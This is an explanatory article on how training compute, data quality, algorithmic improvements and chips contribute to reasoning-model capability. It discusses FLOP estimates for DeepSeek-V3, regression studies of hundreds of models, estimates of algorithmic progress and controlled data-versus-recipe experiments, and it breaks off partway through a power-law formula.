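# How compute, data, algorithms and chip quality contribute to the capability of reasoning models

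## What goes into a reasoning model

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI popularised the term with o1-preview in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which had similar test scores. In 2025, reasoning systems from Google and OpenAI solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Epoch Capabilities Index measures progress more broadly by combining many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on AI development, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the best score has climbed by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without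 reasoning training.

Developers can buy more computation, gather better data, find better algorithms or use better chips, and they generally do all of these at once. How much each input contributes also matters to governments, because rules that target compute affect what models can do only to the extent that compute does. Some laws place duties on a developer once a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a threshold. Export controls limit who may buy the most advanced AI chips.

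### From raw text to a finished answer

Developers begin by collecting text such as web pages, books and computer code. They remove duplicates and low-quality text and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how it predicts the next token from the ones before it.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this trillions of times produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about language, facts, mathematics and code but has no particular tendency to answer questions. This stage needs the most text and usually the most compute. Bengio and colleagues describe runs of weeks or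 months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, but a smaller cluster can suffice. DeepSeek (2024) reports pretraining DeepSeek-V3 in just under two months on 2,048 Nvidia chips. DeepSeek then trained the model further on longer texts, until it could handle 128,000 tokens at a time. That extension matters for reasoning because a model's earlier steps must remain available to it as it generates new ones.

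Supervised fine-tuning trains the base model to predict the next token again, this time on a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection of problems with worked solutions, so that it learns to lay out its steps. Good solutions are scarce, and developers often take them from an existing model. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron Ultra on solutions from R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, as Epoch AI noted in 2025. This stage can take very little compute. All the training that DeepSeek-V3 received after pretraining and the extension to longer texts took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, though this leaves out the compute used for the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek copied into it.

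In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text it writes itself. It receives a problem without a solution and writes its own attempts, called rollouts. A program checks each attempt by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code the model wrote. The algorithm then makes the token choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. A common version compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. For Phi-4-reasoning, Microsoft ran 90 rounds, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem, or about 46,000 rollouts. Most models are also trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, which affects their style more than their reasoning.

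The reinforcement learning stage uses problems with checkable answers, and compute for generating attempts. It also makes different demands on the chips. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch parameters and stored intermediate results from memory, so memory speed can limit the work more than arithmetic speed. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) call the rate at which a model can generate samples a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

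After training, the model's parameters no longer change. When a user asks a question, the model writes a chain of thought token by token, then an answer. More compute at this stage allows a longer chain or several attempts, which often improves the answer on hard problems.

### Two ways to count compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining a simple rule gives a good estimate:

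**pretraining compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes 2 FLOP, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or another 4.

The rule needs care with the mixture of experts, a design that many recent models share. In an ordinary "dense" model, every parameter works on every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, developers split a large part of each layer into many small sub-networks, called experts, and add a router. The router scores how well each expert suits a token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs, giving more weight to higher-scoring experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 of these experts in a layer and uses eight for each token, along with one shared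 expert that processes every token. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) points out that only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, about one in eighteen, are active for any one token. The rest take up memory but require no arithmetic for that token.

The number that belongs in the formula is therefore the active one. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the sum is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

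or roughly a 3 followed by 24 zeros. With all 671 billion parameters the result would be eighteen times too high.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ from its own scaling formulas. Zhao and colleagues give about 250 billion FLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ over the whole run. Their figure is higher probably because it includes the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which the simple rule ignores. For Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion parameters, they give 2,448 billion FLOP per token, almost ten times as much, and they claim that the mixture-of-experts design performs comparably or better. They are DeepSeek engineers and therefore not neutral, but this algorithmic change does reduce the amount of arithmetic.

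Running a trained model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. A 10,000-token chain of thought from DeepSeek-V3, or from a model of the same size, therefore takes about 7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. That is several billion times less than the pretraining run, but the total adds up for a popular service that answers a great many questions.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

**delivered compute = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × time**

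Peak FLOP/s is the fastest rate at which a chip can do arithmetic. Utilisation is the share of that peak the chip achieves in real work. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The number of chips and the length of the run depend on money and supply. Peak FLOP/s depends on the chip's design, and utilisation depends largely on the engineers' skill and partly on the memory and network.

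DeepSeek's run can be used to check one formula against the other. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, made to comply with export rules. Epoch AI puts the H100's peak at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. If the H800 matches it, the cluster could have delivered at most 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 3.3 × 10²⁴ from the first formula would then mean a utilisation of 34 percent, within the 30 to 40 percent that Epoch AI regards as typical of large training runs. However, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation was only 17 percent, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which peak it uses.

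### How fast the inputs are growing

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, and Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six. Bengio and colleagues give the same figure and report that training datasets grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Epoch AI's page on dataset size gives a faster rate for language models, a factor of 3.7 each year, but the page is undated and its list of models ends in August 2025.

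The first formula implies that if compute grows fivefold a year and the number of tokens grows 2.5-fold, the number of active parameters doubles each year. If tokens grow 3.7-fold, parameters grow by only about a third. Both results are rough, because the rates come from different sets of models and different periods.

Most of the growth in compute comes from higher spending. *Trends in AI* reports that the cost of training is rising 3.5 times a year and that the performance per dollar of chips has risen 1.49 times a year since 2023. Together, these imply that compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the observed fivefold growth. Part of the extra spending has gone into longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and has contributed roughly a third of the growth in compute since 2018. It expects runs to stop getting longer at around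 nine months, which leading developers would reach in about 2027, because longer runs would not make economic sense.

Chip supply is another limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, half as fast as the compute in the largest runs. If both rates continued, the share of the world's AI computing used by a single run would roughly double every year, which cannot go on for long.

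### Putting different improvements on one scale

More compute, cleaner data and a new training method may all raise a test score, but the score alone doesn't give a common unit for comparing them. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring each improvement by the amount of compute that would have had the same effect, which they call the compute-equivalent gain.

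In an invented example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP solves 40 percent of the problems on a mathematics test, and 55 percent after its developer fine-tunes it on worked solutions. Experience with similar models suggests that reaching 55 percent without the fine-tuning would have taken 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The compute-equivalent gain of the fine-tuning is therefore 5 × 10²⁴ divided by 10²⁴, or 5. Both models must make the best use of their compute, or the measured gain would include improvement that comes from correcting a mistake in the earlier training.

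The hard step is estimating how much compute would have been needed without the improvement, because nobody trains the unimproved model to measure it. Davidson and colleagues used published cases in which a smaller, improved model beat a larger, unimproved one, rather than running their own experiments, and this often gives only a lower bound on the gain. They also warn that a gain of 5 on one test does not make a technique as useful as five times the training compute, because more pretraining tends to help on all kinds of tasks, while most techniques help only on particular kinds.

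### Why compute has no single share

Progress in reasoning models can't be divided into a unique percentage for each input, because the inputs multiply. Suppose a new model uses 100 times the compute of its predecessor and methods that are ten times as efficient. Researchers call the product, here a factor of 1,000, the growth in effective compute. Removing the extra compute would eliminate 99 percent of the new model's effective compute, and removing the better methods would eliminate 90 percent, which adds up to 189 percent. Counting factors of ten instead gives compute two thirds of the credit and methods one third. This is a sensible convention, because test scores tend to rise by similar steps each time compute grows tenfold, but it is not the only possible one. The result also depends on the baseline. If the comparison starts after the jump in compute and before the change in methods,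 methods get all the credit.

Even the factor of ten for methods may not be fixed. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Epoch AI reports it, compared the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Both scales are far smaller than a real training run, so the pattern may not hold at larger scales. Where it does hold, part of the benefit of the better algorithm appears only with more compute, and that part can't be credited to either the algorithm or the compute alone.

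Compute also contributes indirectly, by improving algorithms and data. Developers use it to run experiments that lead to better algorithms. DeepSeek put the cost of its training run at $5.576 million and stated that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. According to Bengio and colleagues, research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute. When a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, the compute used to train the large model improves the small model's training data.

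The choice of benchmark can change the answer more than any of this. Davidson and colleagues estimated that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions, gained a factor of more than 3,900 on following instructions and nothing on many other language tests. Careful selection of fine-tuning data gave a factor of about 5 on science and engineering tests and more than 67 on mathematics. The models are old and the figures rough, but a share calculated from mathematics scores cannot represent capability in general.

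Finally, how much training compute contributes depends on whether one asks about the best models or about a fixed level of capability. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much, and that increase is part of how the best models improved. But OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used less than twice the compute of GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Extra compute in the training run explains almost none of that difference. Even among leading models, the better one did not always take more compute to train. Bengio and colleagues note that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks.

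## What comparisons across many models say about compute

GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are only one pair of models, and another pair could support the opposite conclusion. Comparing hundreds of models averages out the peculiarities of individual models, though it has its own problems. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) at MIT compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. Most of the models come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models.

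### The regression

Test scores can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent, so a straight line fits them badly. The MIT group therefore converted each score, after correcting it for lucky guesses, to log-odds: the natural logarithm of the score divided by one minus the score. A score of 50 percent becomes 0, 30 percent becomes −0.85 and 85 percent becomes 1.73. They then fitted this equation:

**log-odds = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual**

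The period effect is the same for all models released within the same nine to twelve months, and represents progress shared across the field. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, represents whatever lets one company consistently get more out of its compute than another. The residual covers everything else, including fine-tuning, specialisation and luck.

The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. Dividing any other effect by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. The period effect rises by 0.69 between the first period and the last, so a developer in early 2023 would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)) to match a model from late 2024.

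The developer effects are larger. DeepSeek is an estimated 2.3 times as efficient as small developers at turning compute into performance, and Microsoft and Nvidia are about 61 times as efficient. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are nearly as large as the effects, so their rankings are unreliable. Efficiency also varies among models from the same developer, with the model at the 90th percentile 41 times as efficient as the one at the 10th.

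The best models of the first and last periods show how these factors compare with the growth of compute. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30.2 percent in the first period, and GPT-4.5 scored 84.6 percent in the last. In the study's data, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, or 3.7 factors of ten. At 0.79 per factor of ten, that adds 2.9 to the log-odds, which is enough on its own to raise a score of 30 percent to 89 percent. Shared progress of 7.5 times, or 0.88 factors of ten, adds 0.7, which would raise the same score only to 46 percent.

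When Mertens and colleagues repeated the comparison without the models for which they had only third-party estimates of compute, DeepSeek-V3 became the best model of the last period.

| Contribution to the gain over Llama 2 70B, in log-odds | GPT-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | +1.5 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |

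GPT-4.5 gained 2.5 in total, so compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. The negative entry for the individual model means that OpenAI, by its own standard, got less out of GPT-4.5's compute than Meta got out of Llama 2 70B's.

### A third of the variation, most of the frontier

The headline result is that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Yet across all 809 models it explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Developer and period effects together explain another 21 percent, and 47 percent remains in the residual. (To share out the credit, the authors used the Shapley method, which averages a factor's contribution over every order in which one could add the factors.)

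These results are compatible because one concerns the spread among all models and the other concerns models picked for being the best of their time. Many leaderboard models have almost the same compute. The study's data include 770 leaderboard models built on only 211 base models, and fine-tuned versions of one base usually have the same compute as that base, so compute can't explain any difference between them.

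A tenfold difference in compute between two models corresponds to 0.79 in log-odds. The 41-fold spread within a single developer corresponds to about 1.3, so a good recipe can easily make up for having only a tenth of the compute, but not for having only a five-thousandth.

Below the frontier, the pattern is nearly reversed. Google's Flan-UL2 passed a modest score of 15 percent by January 2023. The smallest model from a major developer to pass it later, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, used one fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to that reduction. With small developers included, the compute needed to pass 15 percent fell by a factor of nearly 8,000.

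### How firm the frontier result is

The 80 to 90 percent figure depends on the compute level at which counting starts. The underlying shares, 77 percent for Llama 2 70B and 88 percent for GPT-4.5, follow from the published coefficients if compute is counted from 10¹⁸ FLOP upwards. Counting from 10²¹ FLOP instead gives 62 and 84 percent. The regression provides no reason to prefer either starting point, so the gain between the two models is a better guide than either share.

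That gain in turn depends on a guess about GPT-4.5's training compute. The estimate, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, comes from the website LifeArchitect.AI and is eight times the largest training run in Epoch AI's data. If GPT-4.5 instead took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute grew by a factor of about 630, which still contributes 2.2 of the 2.5.

The slope, β, makes more difference. It fell to 0.47 when Mertens and colleagues included only the larger half of the major developers' models. At that value, a 630-fold increase in compute contributes 1.3, about half of the gain. The estimate of shared progress is just as sensitive to the sample. It drops from 7.5-fold to about twofold among all models from major developers, and rises to about 51-fold among the larger half.

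The study overstates DeepSeek-V3's training compute. It lists 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what the formula gives when it counts all of the model's parameters instead of only the active ones. The correct figure, 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is only about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At a slope of 0.79, that difference accounts for 0.5 of the 1.8 gain in log-odds, instead of 1.5. So compute explains roughly a quarter of the improvement in the comparison that avoids LifeArchitect's guesses. The same error would make DeepSeek, which ranks last in efficiency among the ten major developers, look less efficient than it is. A proper correction would require refitting the regression, since other mixture-of-experts models may have the same problem.

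The claim that compute drove the frontier therefore holds for GPT-4.5, where compute's share could plausibly be anywhere from half to nearly all, but not for DeepSeek-V3.

### Progress as what compute leaves over

Like related estimates, the 7.5-fold figure comes from calculating how much of the improvement more compute should have produced and attributing the rest to algorithmic progress. Spread over the roughly twenty months between the middle of the first period and the middle of the last, it comes to about 3.5-fold a year. However, the regression places the entire rise between the first and second of the three periods, so an annual rate makes the progress look steadier than the data suggest.

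*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) adds terms for improvement over time to scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and data. Across models from 2012 to 2023, the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, and growth in compute contributed more to overall improvement than algorithms did. Using updated data, Epoch AI gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5- to 64-fold for the threefold estimate. The study covers only pretraining, and its data end before reasoning models began.

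Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to solve a different problem first, because no single benchmark lasts long enough to track years of progress. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability number per model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Then they assumed that

**capability = k × ln(compute) + b**

where k is the return on compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family the recipe stays the same, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year.

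The range is wide, from 1 to 50-fold, mostly because k is so uncertain. The Llama 3.1 models give a k of 0.12 and a rate of 20-fold a year, while Llama 2 gives fourfold. When compute has little effect on capability, the method attributes more of the observed improvement to b. The estimate is based on twelve models from one company, none of them a reasoning model.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, gives a much higher figure and does not use k. For several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, it tracks how the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score fell over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which is rounded to 60 in the title. Taking other evidence into account, the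 author estimates 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the gap comes from measuring different things. MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how quickly other developers can repeat a known achievement with less compute. They can learn from the first developer's methods or train on its model's outputs, but neither lets anyone reach a new level of capability. Mertens and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters within a single dataset. The average model in their data became 7.5 times as efficient, while the least compute needed to reach a fixed score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers and nearly 8,000 among all developers.

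The fall in the least compute needed to reach a given score can also be easily exaggerated. If the compute estimates contain errors, the model with the most understated compute tends to set the record. The fall also looks steeper if the first model to reach the score used an unusually large amount of compute. At a score of 45, the first model is xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute. The field did not improve tenfold in that week, but the calculated decline at that score is about 30,000-fold a year, compared with twofold at a score of 50.

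Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The author removed both and still got 44-fold and 16-fold, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still considered the method unreliable, because its results vary so widely and change with choices that shouldn't matter, but he agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up. The remaining disagreement is smaller than the headline suggests. For the year to September 2026, Shah forecast a fall of about 13-fold in the compute needed for a score of 65, and MIRI forecast 20-fold.

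All the methods of subtraction share a deeper problem. Compute and algorithms have improved together, so the data contain few cases of old methods with a lot of compute or new methods with very little. The variation that does exist may mislead, because developers choose their compute partly according to how good their algorithms are, as Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. If the companies with the best methods also attract the most money and train the largest models, the regression attributes to compute some of what their methods achieved, and it underestimates algorithmic progress over time. If companies with better methods use less compute, the error is in the opposite direction. *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress* describes a simulation in which the estimate was off by as much as a factor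 of four in either direction, along with weak evidence that the 2024 estimate was nine times too high. The MIT regression partly corrects for this bias because its developer effects absorb any advantage that a company keeps throughout, but an advantage that comes and goes still distorts the slope.

Algorithmic progress may not have a single annual rate. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a 2024 essay, distinguishes how much more compute 2020 algorithms would need to match those of 2024 from how much less 2024 algorithms would need to match those of 2020. The two measures differ if newer methods help more at larger scales, as the transformer did in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). That study estimates that the methods it covers give a total gain of about 3,360-fold at recent training scales, but perhaps only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues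 looked for the same pattern by checking whether the slope steepens over time. Their estimates rise, but by less than the standard errors, so their data on 809 models don't settle the question.

### What carries over to reasoning models

These studies are less informative about reasoning models because they don't count all the compute. Multiplying parameters by training tokens leaves out reinforcement learning rollouts, the training of any teacher model, and the compute used for thinking during the test. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small early language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. In a regression this would appear as a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, because the compute used to train the teacher isn't counted. All these omissions make better methods appear to contribute more than they do, since the effect of uncounted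 compute ends up in the residual.

The gains that compute doesn't explain may also include the effect of better data. The MIT group lists high-quality datasets and teacher models among the possible ingredients of the secret sauce, and Epoch AI's review argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data. Separating data from algorithms requires controlled experiments, such as those in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which vary one while holding the other fixed.

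Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they lacked data on the models' inference compute. Adding these models did not change the estimated contribution of each factor across the whole sample, as expected since it has more than 800 models. At the frontier, adding them reduced the estimated contribution of scale to progress, although compute remained the largest factor.

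The results for mathematics, where reasoning training helps most, show the same pattern. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics, compute's share at the frontier was lower than in the first analysis and fell from 75 to 73 percent over the period. Shared progress was worth an 11-fold gain. The spread between efficient and inefficient models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers aimed their training at mathematics.

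Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show what the residual can contain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model released seven and a half months later and trained with about a tenth of the compute. The newer model scored clearly higher, but the two base models, before post-training, were very close. This suggests that better pretraining let Alibaba match the older model with a tenth of the compute, and that later training and longer thinking produced the lead. Although smaller, the newer model cost more to run on the tests because it wrote many more tokens.

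Direct measurements of the effect of reasoning training are rough. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on MATH and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by as much as they would have with about ten times the training compute. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compares 19 open models and finds that the type of training accounts for 86 percent of the variation in success on its task, while model size adds only about 3 percentage points. But the base models were limited to a single token, while others could write up to 500 before answering, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of compute used during the test.

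*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contains the most useful later regression. It is larger, covering about 7,000 models released up to March 2026, and includes newer families such as Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. For each amount of pretraining compute, the paper estimates a ceiling rather than an average score. The ceiling is the score that only one model in fifty exceeds after all its later training. The paper then tests whether a ceiling fitted to one period still holds in the next.

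On MMLU-Pro and three of the other five tests, pretraining compute set a fairly stable limit on scores, and new post-training methods barely moved it. On MATH Level 5, the limit kept rising. For a model with 13 billion parameters, it rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end, compared with a rise from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues tested the newer models with the old leaderboard's procedure, which predates reasoning models and may understate their capability.

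Compute still appears to matter for mathematics. A model with 13 billion parameters is small, but training it on 15 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Meta used to train Llama 2 70B. Plotting MATH scores against compute instead of size shows that the ceiling rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute, with little sign of improvement among those with less.

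## Better data and better algorithms in pretraining

Separating the effect of better data from that of better algorithms requires a controlled experiment. In August 2025, Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, proposed training models on an old and a new dataset, each with an old and a new training recipe, while keeping compute fixed. He expected the datasets to matter more than the recipes. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Jerry Han published a small-scale experiment of this kind, in which the datasets did matter more.

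### Seven recipes and seven datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one openly published recipe and one public dataset. A recipe covers the network design, the optimisation algorithm and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. The recipes range from OpenAI's GPT-2 to the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, contains text that a trained classifier picked out of scrapes of the whole web as most likely to improve a model.

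Patel and Han trained combinations of these with five amounts of compute, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and looked for the best split between parameters and tokens each time. They compared the models by their combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. They couldn't use prediction error on a fixed text because they had trained the models on different datasets.

Plotting score against compute gives a curve for each combination, and a compute multiplier is the horizontal distance between two curves. Suppose the curve for the 2019 dataset reaches a certain score at 10¹⁹ FLOP. With the same recipe, the curve for the 2025 dataset reaches that score at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a twelfth of the compute, so the multiplier is 12. The same procedure gives a multiplier of 3.7 for the change in recipe.

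### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han report that the gains from data and recipes are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations of recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and modelled each score as an average plus one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset. That sum explained 88 percent of the variation. The rest is interaction or noise, and noise could be a fair amount of it because each combination was trained only once.

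Going from the 2019 recipe and dataset to those of 2025 raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. The error bars on the annual rate, 1.49 to 1.65, correspond to 11-fold and 20-fold. The combined gain is smaller than the roughly 44-fold (12.0 × 3.7) that would result if the two gains were also independent in terms of compute.

The two results are compatible because a compute multiplier depends on the slope of the curve as well as on the gain in score. Gains that add in score multiply in compute only when the curves are parallel straight lines. In an invented example, newer data add 6 points, a newer recipe adds 3, and the two together add 9. If every curve rises by 5.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, these gains are equivalent to 12, 3.5 and 43 times as much compute. For the 9 points to be equivalent to only 15 times as much, the curve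 for the new recipe and new data would have to rise by 7.7 points per tenfold increase instead of 5.5.

This also affects how much of the gain is credited to data. If both separate multipliers are measured from the 2019 pair, better data account for 92 percent of the joint gain on a log scale when the data change first, and 52 percent when the recipe changes first. Data contribute more than the recipe in either order, but only slightly more when the recipe changes first.

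Oddly, The Pile, a mix of 22 sources including scientific papers, code and patents, did worse than the older and much smaller OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the benchmarks, which consist largely of questions in ordinary English, and they expect different data to do better on tests of coding or problem-solving. They also warn that the results depend on which recipe and dataset represent each year, and that a more thorough search for good training settings could change the multipliers for recipes.

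### Whether the data gain lasts at larger scale

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 330,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in this experiment. Patel and Han think that careful selection may matter less for large models, because a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text. Two other papers support this. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) estimates what share of a web dataset a developer should keep. At 10²³ FLOP, the best choice is the top 10 percent of one collection and the top 30 percent of another, while the fitted formulas imply about 3 percent for both at 10¹⁹ FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that low-quality text hurt models trained with little compute, but the harm disappeared in large models that trained for long enough, and they even benefited from the text.

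A larger dataset helps more as training compute grows. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10²³ FLOP needs about 580 billion tokens, or 64 passes through OpenWebText. At that scale, a modern dataset would have a large advantage over OpenWebText even without better filtering.

Larger runs provide some direct evidence. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT cite a 2024 comparison of datasets at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for their own new dataset, while most of the older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. A roughly tenfold gain therefore seems possible well above 10¹⁹ FLOP, but no such comparison reaches the scale of a leading model.

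Filtering can also improve the data only so far, because it selects from a limited stock of text. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han used are selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, likewise describe filtering as a one-time boost, while data for later stages of training may be easier to expand.

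### The wider case for data

Millidge claims that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress, because developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic (model-written) text aimed at the tasks they want models to perform. His main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 although he considers their architecture and training setup practically identical. He also cites the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, which was around $1 billion each, and believes most of it came from large AI companies.

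Millidge bases this judgement on experience and doesn't give detailed evidence. The Qwen3 comparison is weaker than it sounds, because Qwen3 also had a bigger dataset and some of its advantage must come from the extra compute used to train it. Benchmark scores will also rise faster than general ability if developers choose data to resemble the benchmarks.

Epoch AI considers his argument the best one for the role of data. It adds that if efficiency really grew tenfold a year, the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a roughly millionfold gain, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. But better data may not fully explain the gain either, since some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress. Patel and Han's study can't settle this because it left out synthetic data and text written by experts.

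### Taking a Transformer apart

Ho et al. estimated that the efficiency of language models rose by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT wanted to know which algorithmic inventions were responsible. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in one older component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same prediction error.

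None of these changes doubled efficiency. The AdamW optimiser was 1.67 times as efficient as an older one. A newer method of encoding each token's position in the text gave a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, gave 1.17. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, from after each layer's main computation to before it. Different learning-rate schedules made less than 5 percent difference.

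As in Patel and Han's experiment, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. The separate gains, including the one from replacing the older LSTM design with an early Transformer, multiply to 21.7, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in a Model T. Swapping parts one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each one matters.

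Even with generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better datasets and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total came to a factor of only about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with compute

The proposed answer is that some inventions help more at larger scale. Prediction error has a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the part above the floor, the avoidable error, to a power law:

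**avoidable error = constant × compute^(−α)**

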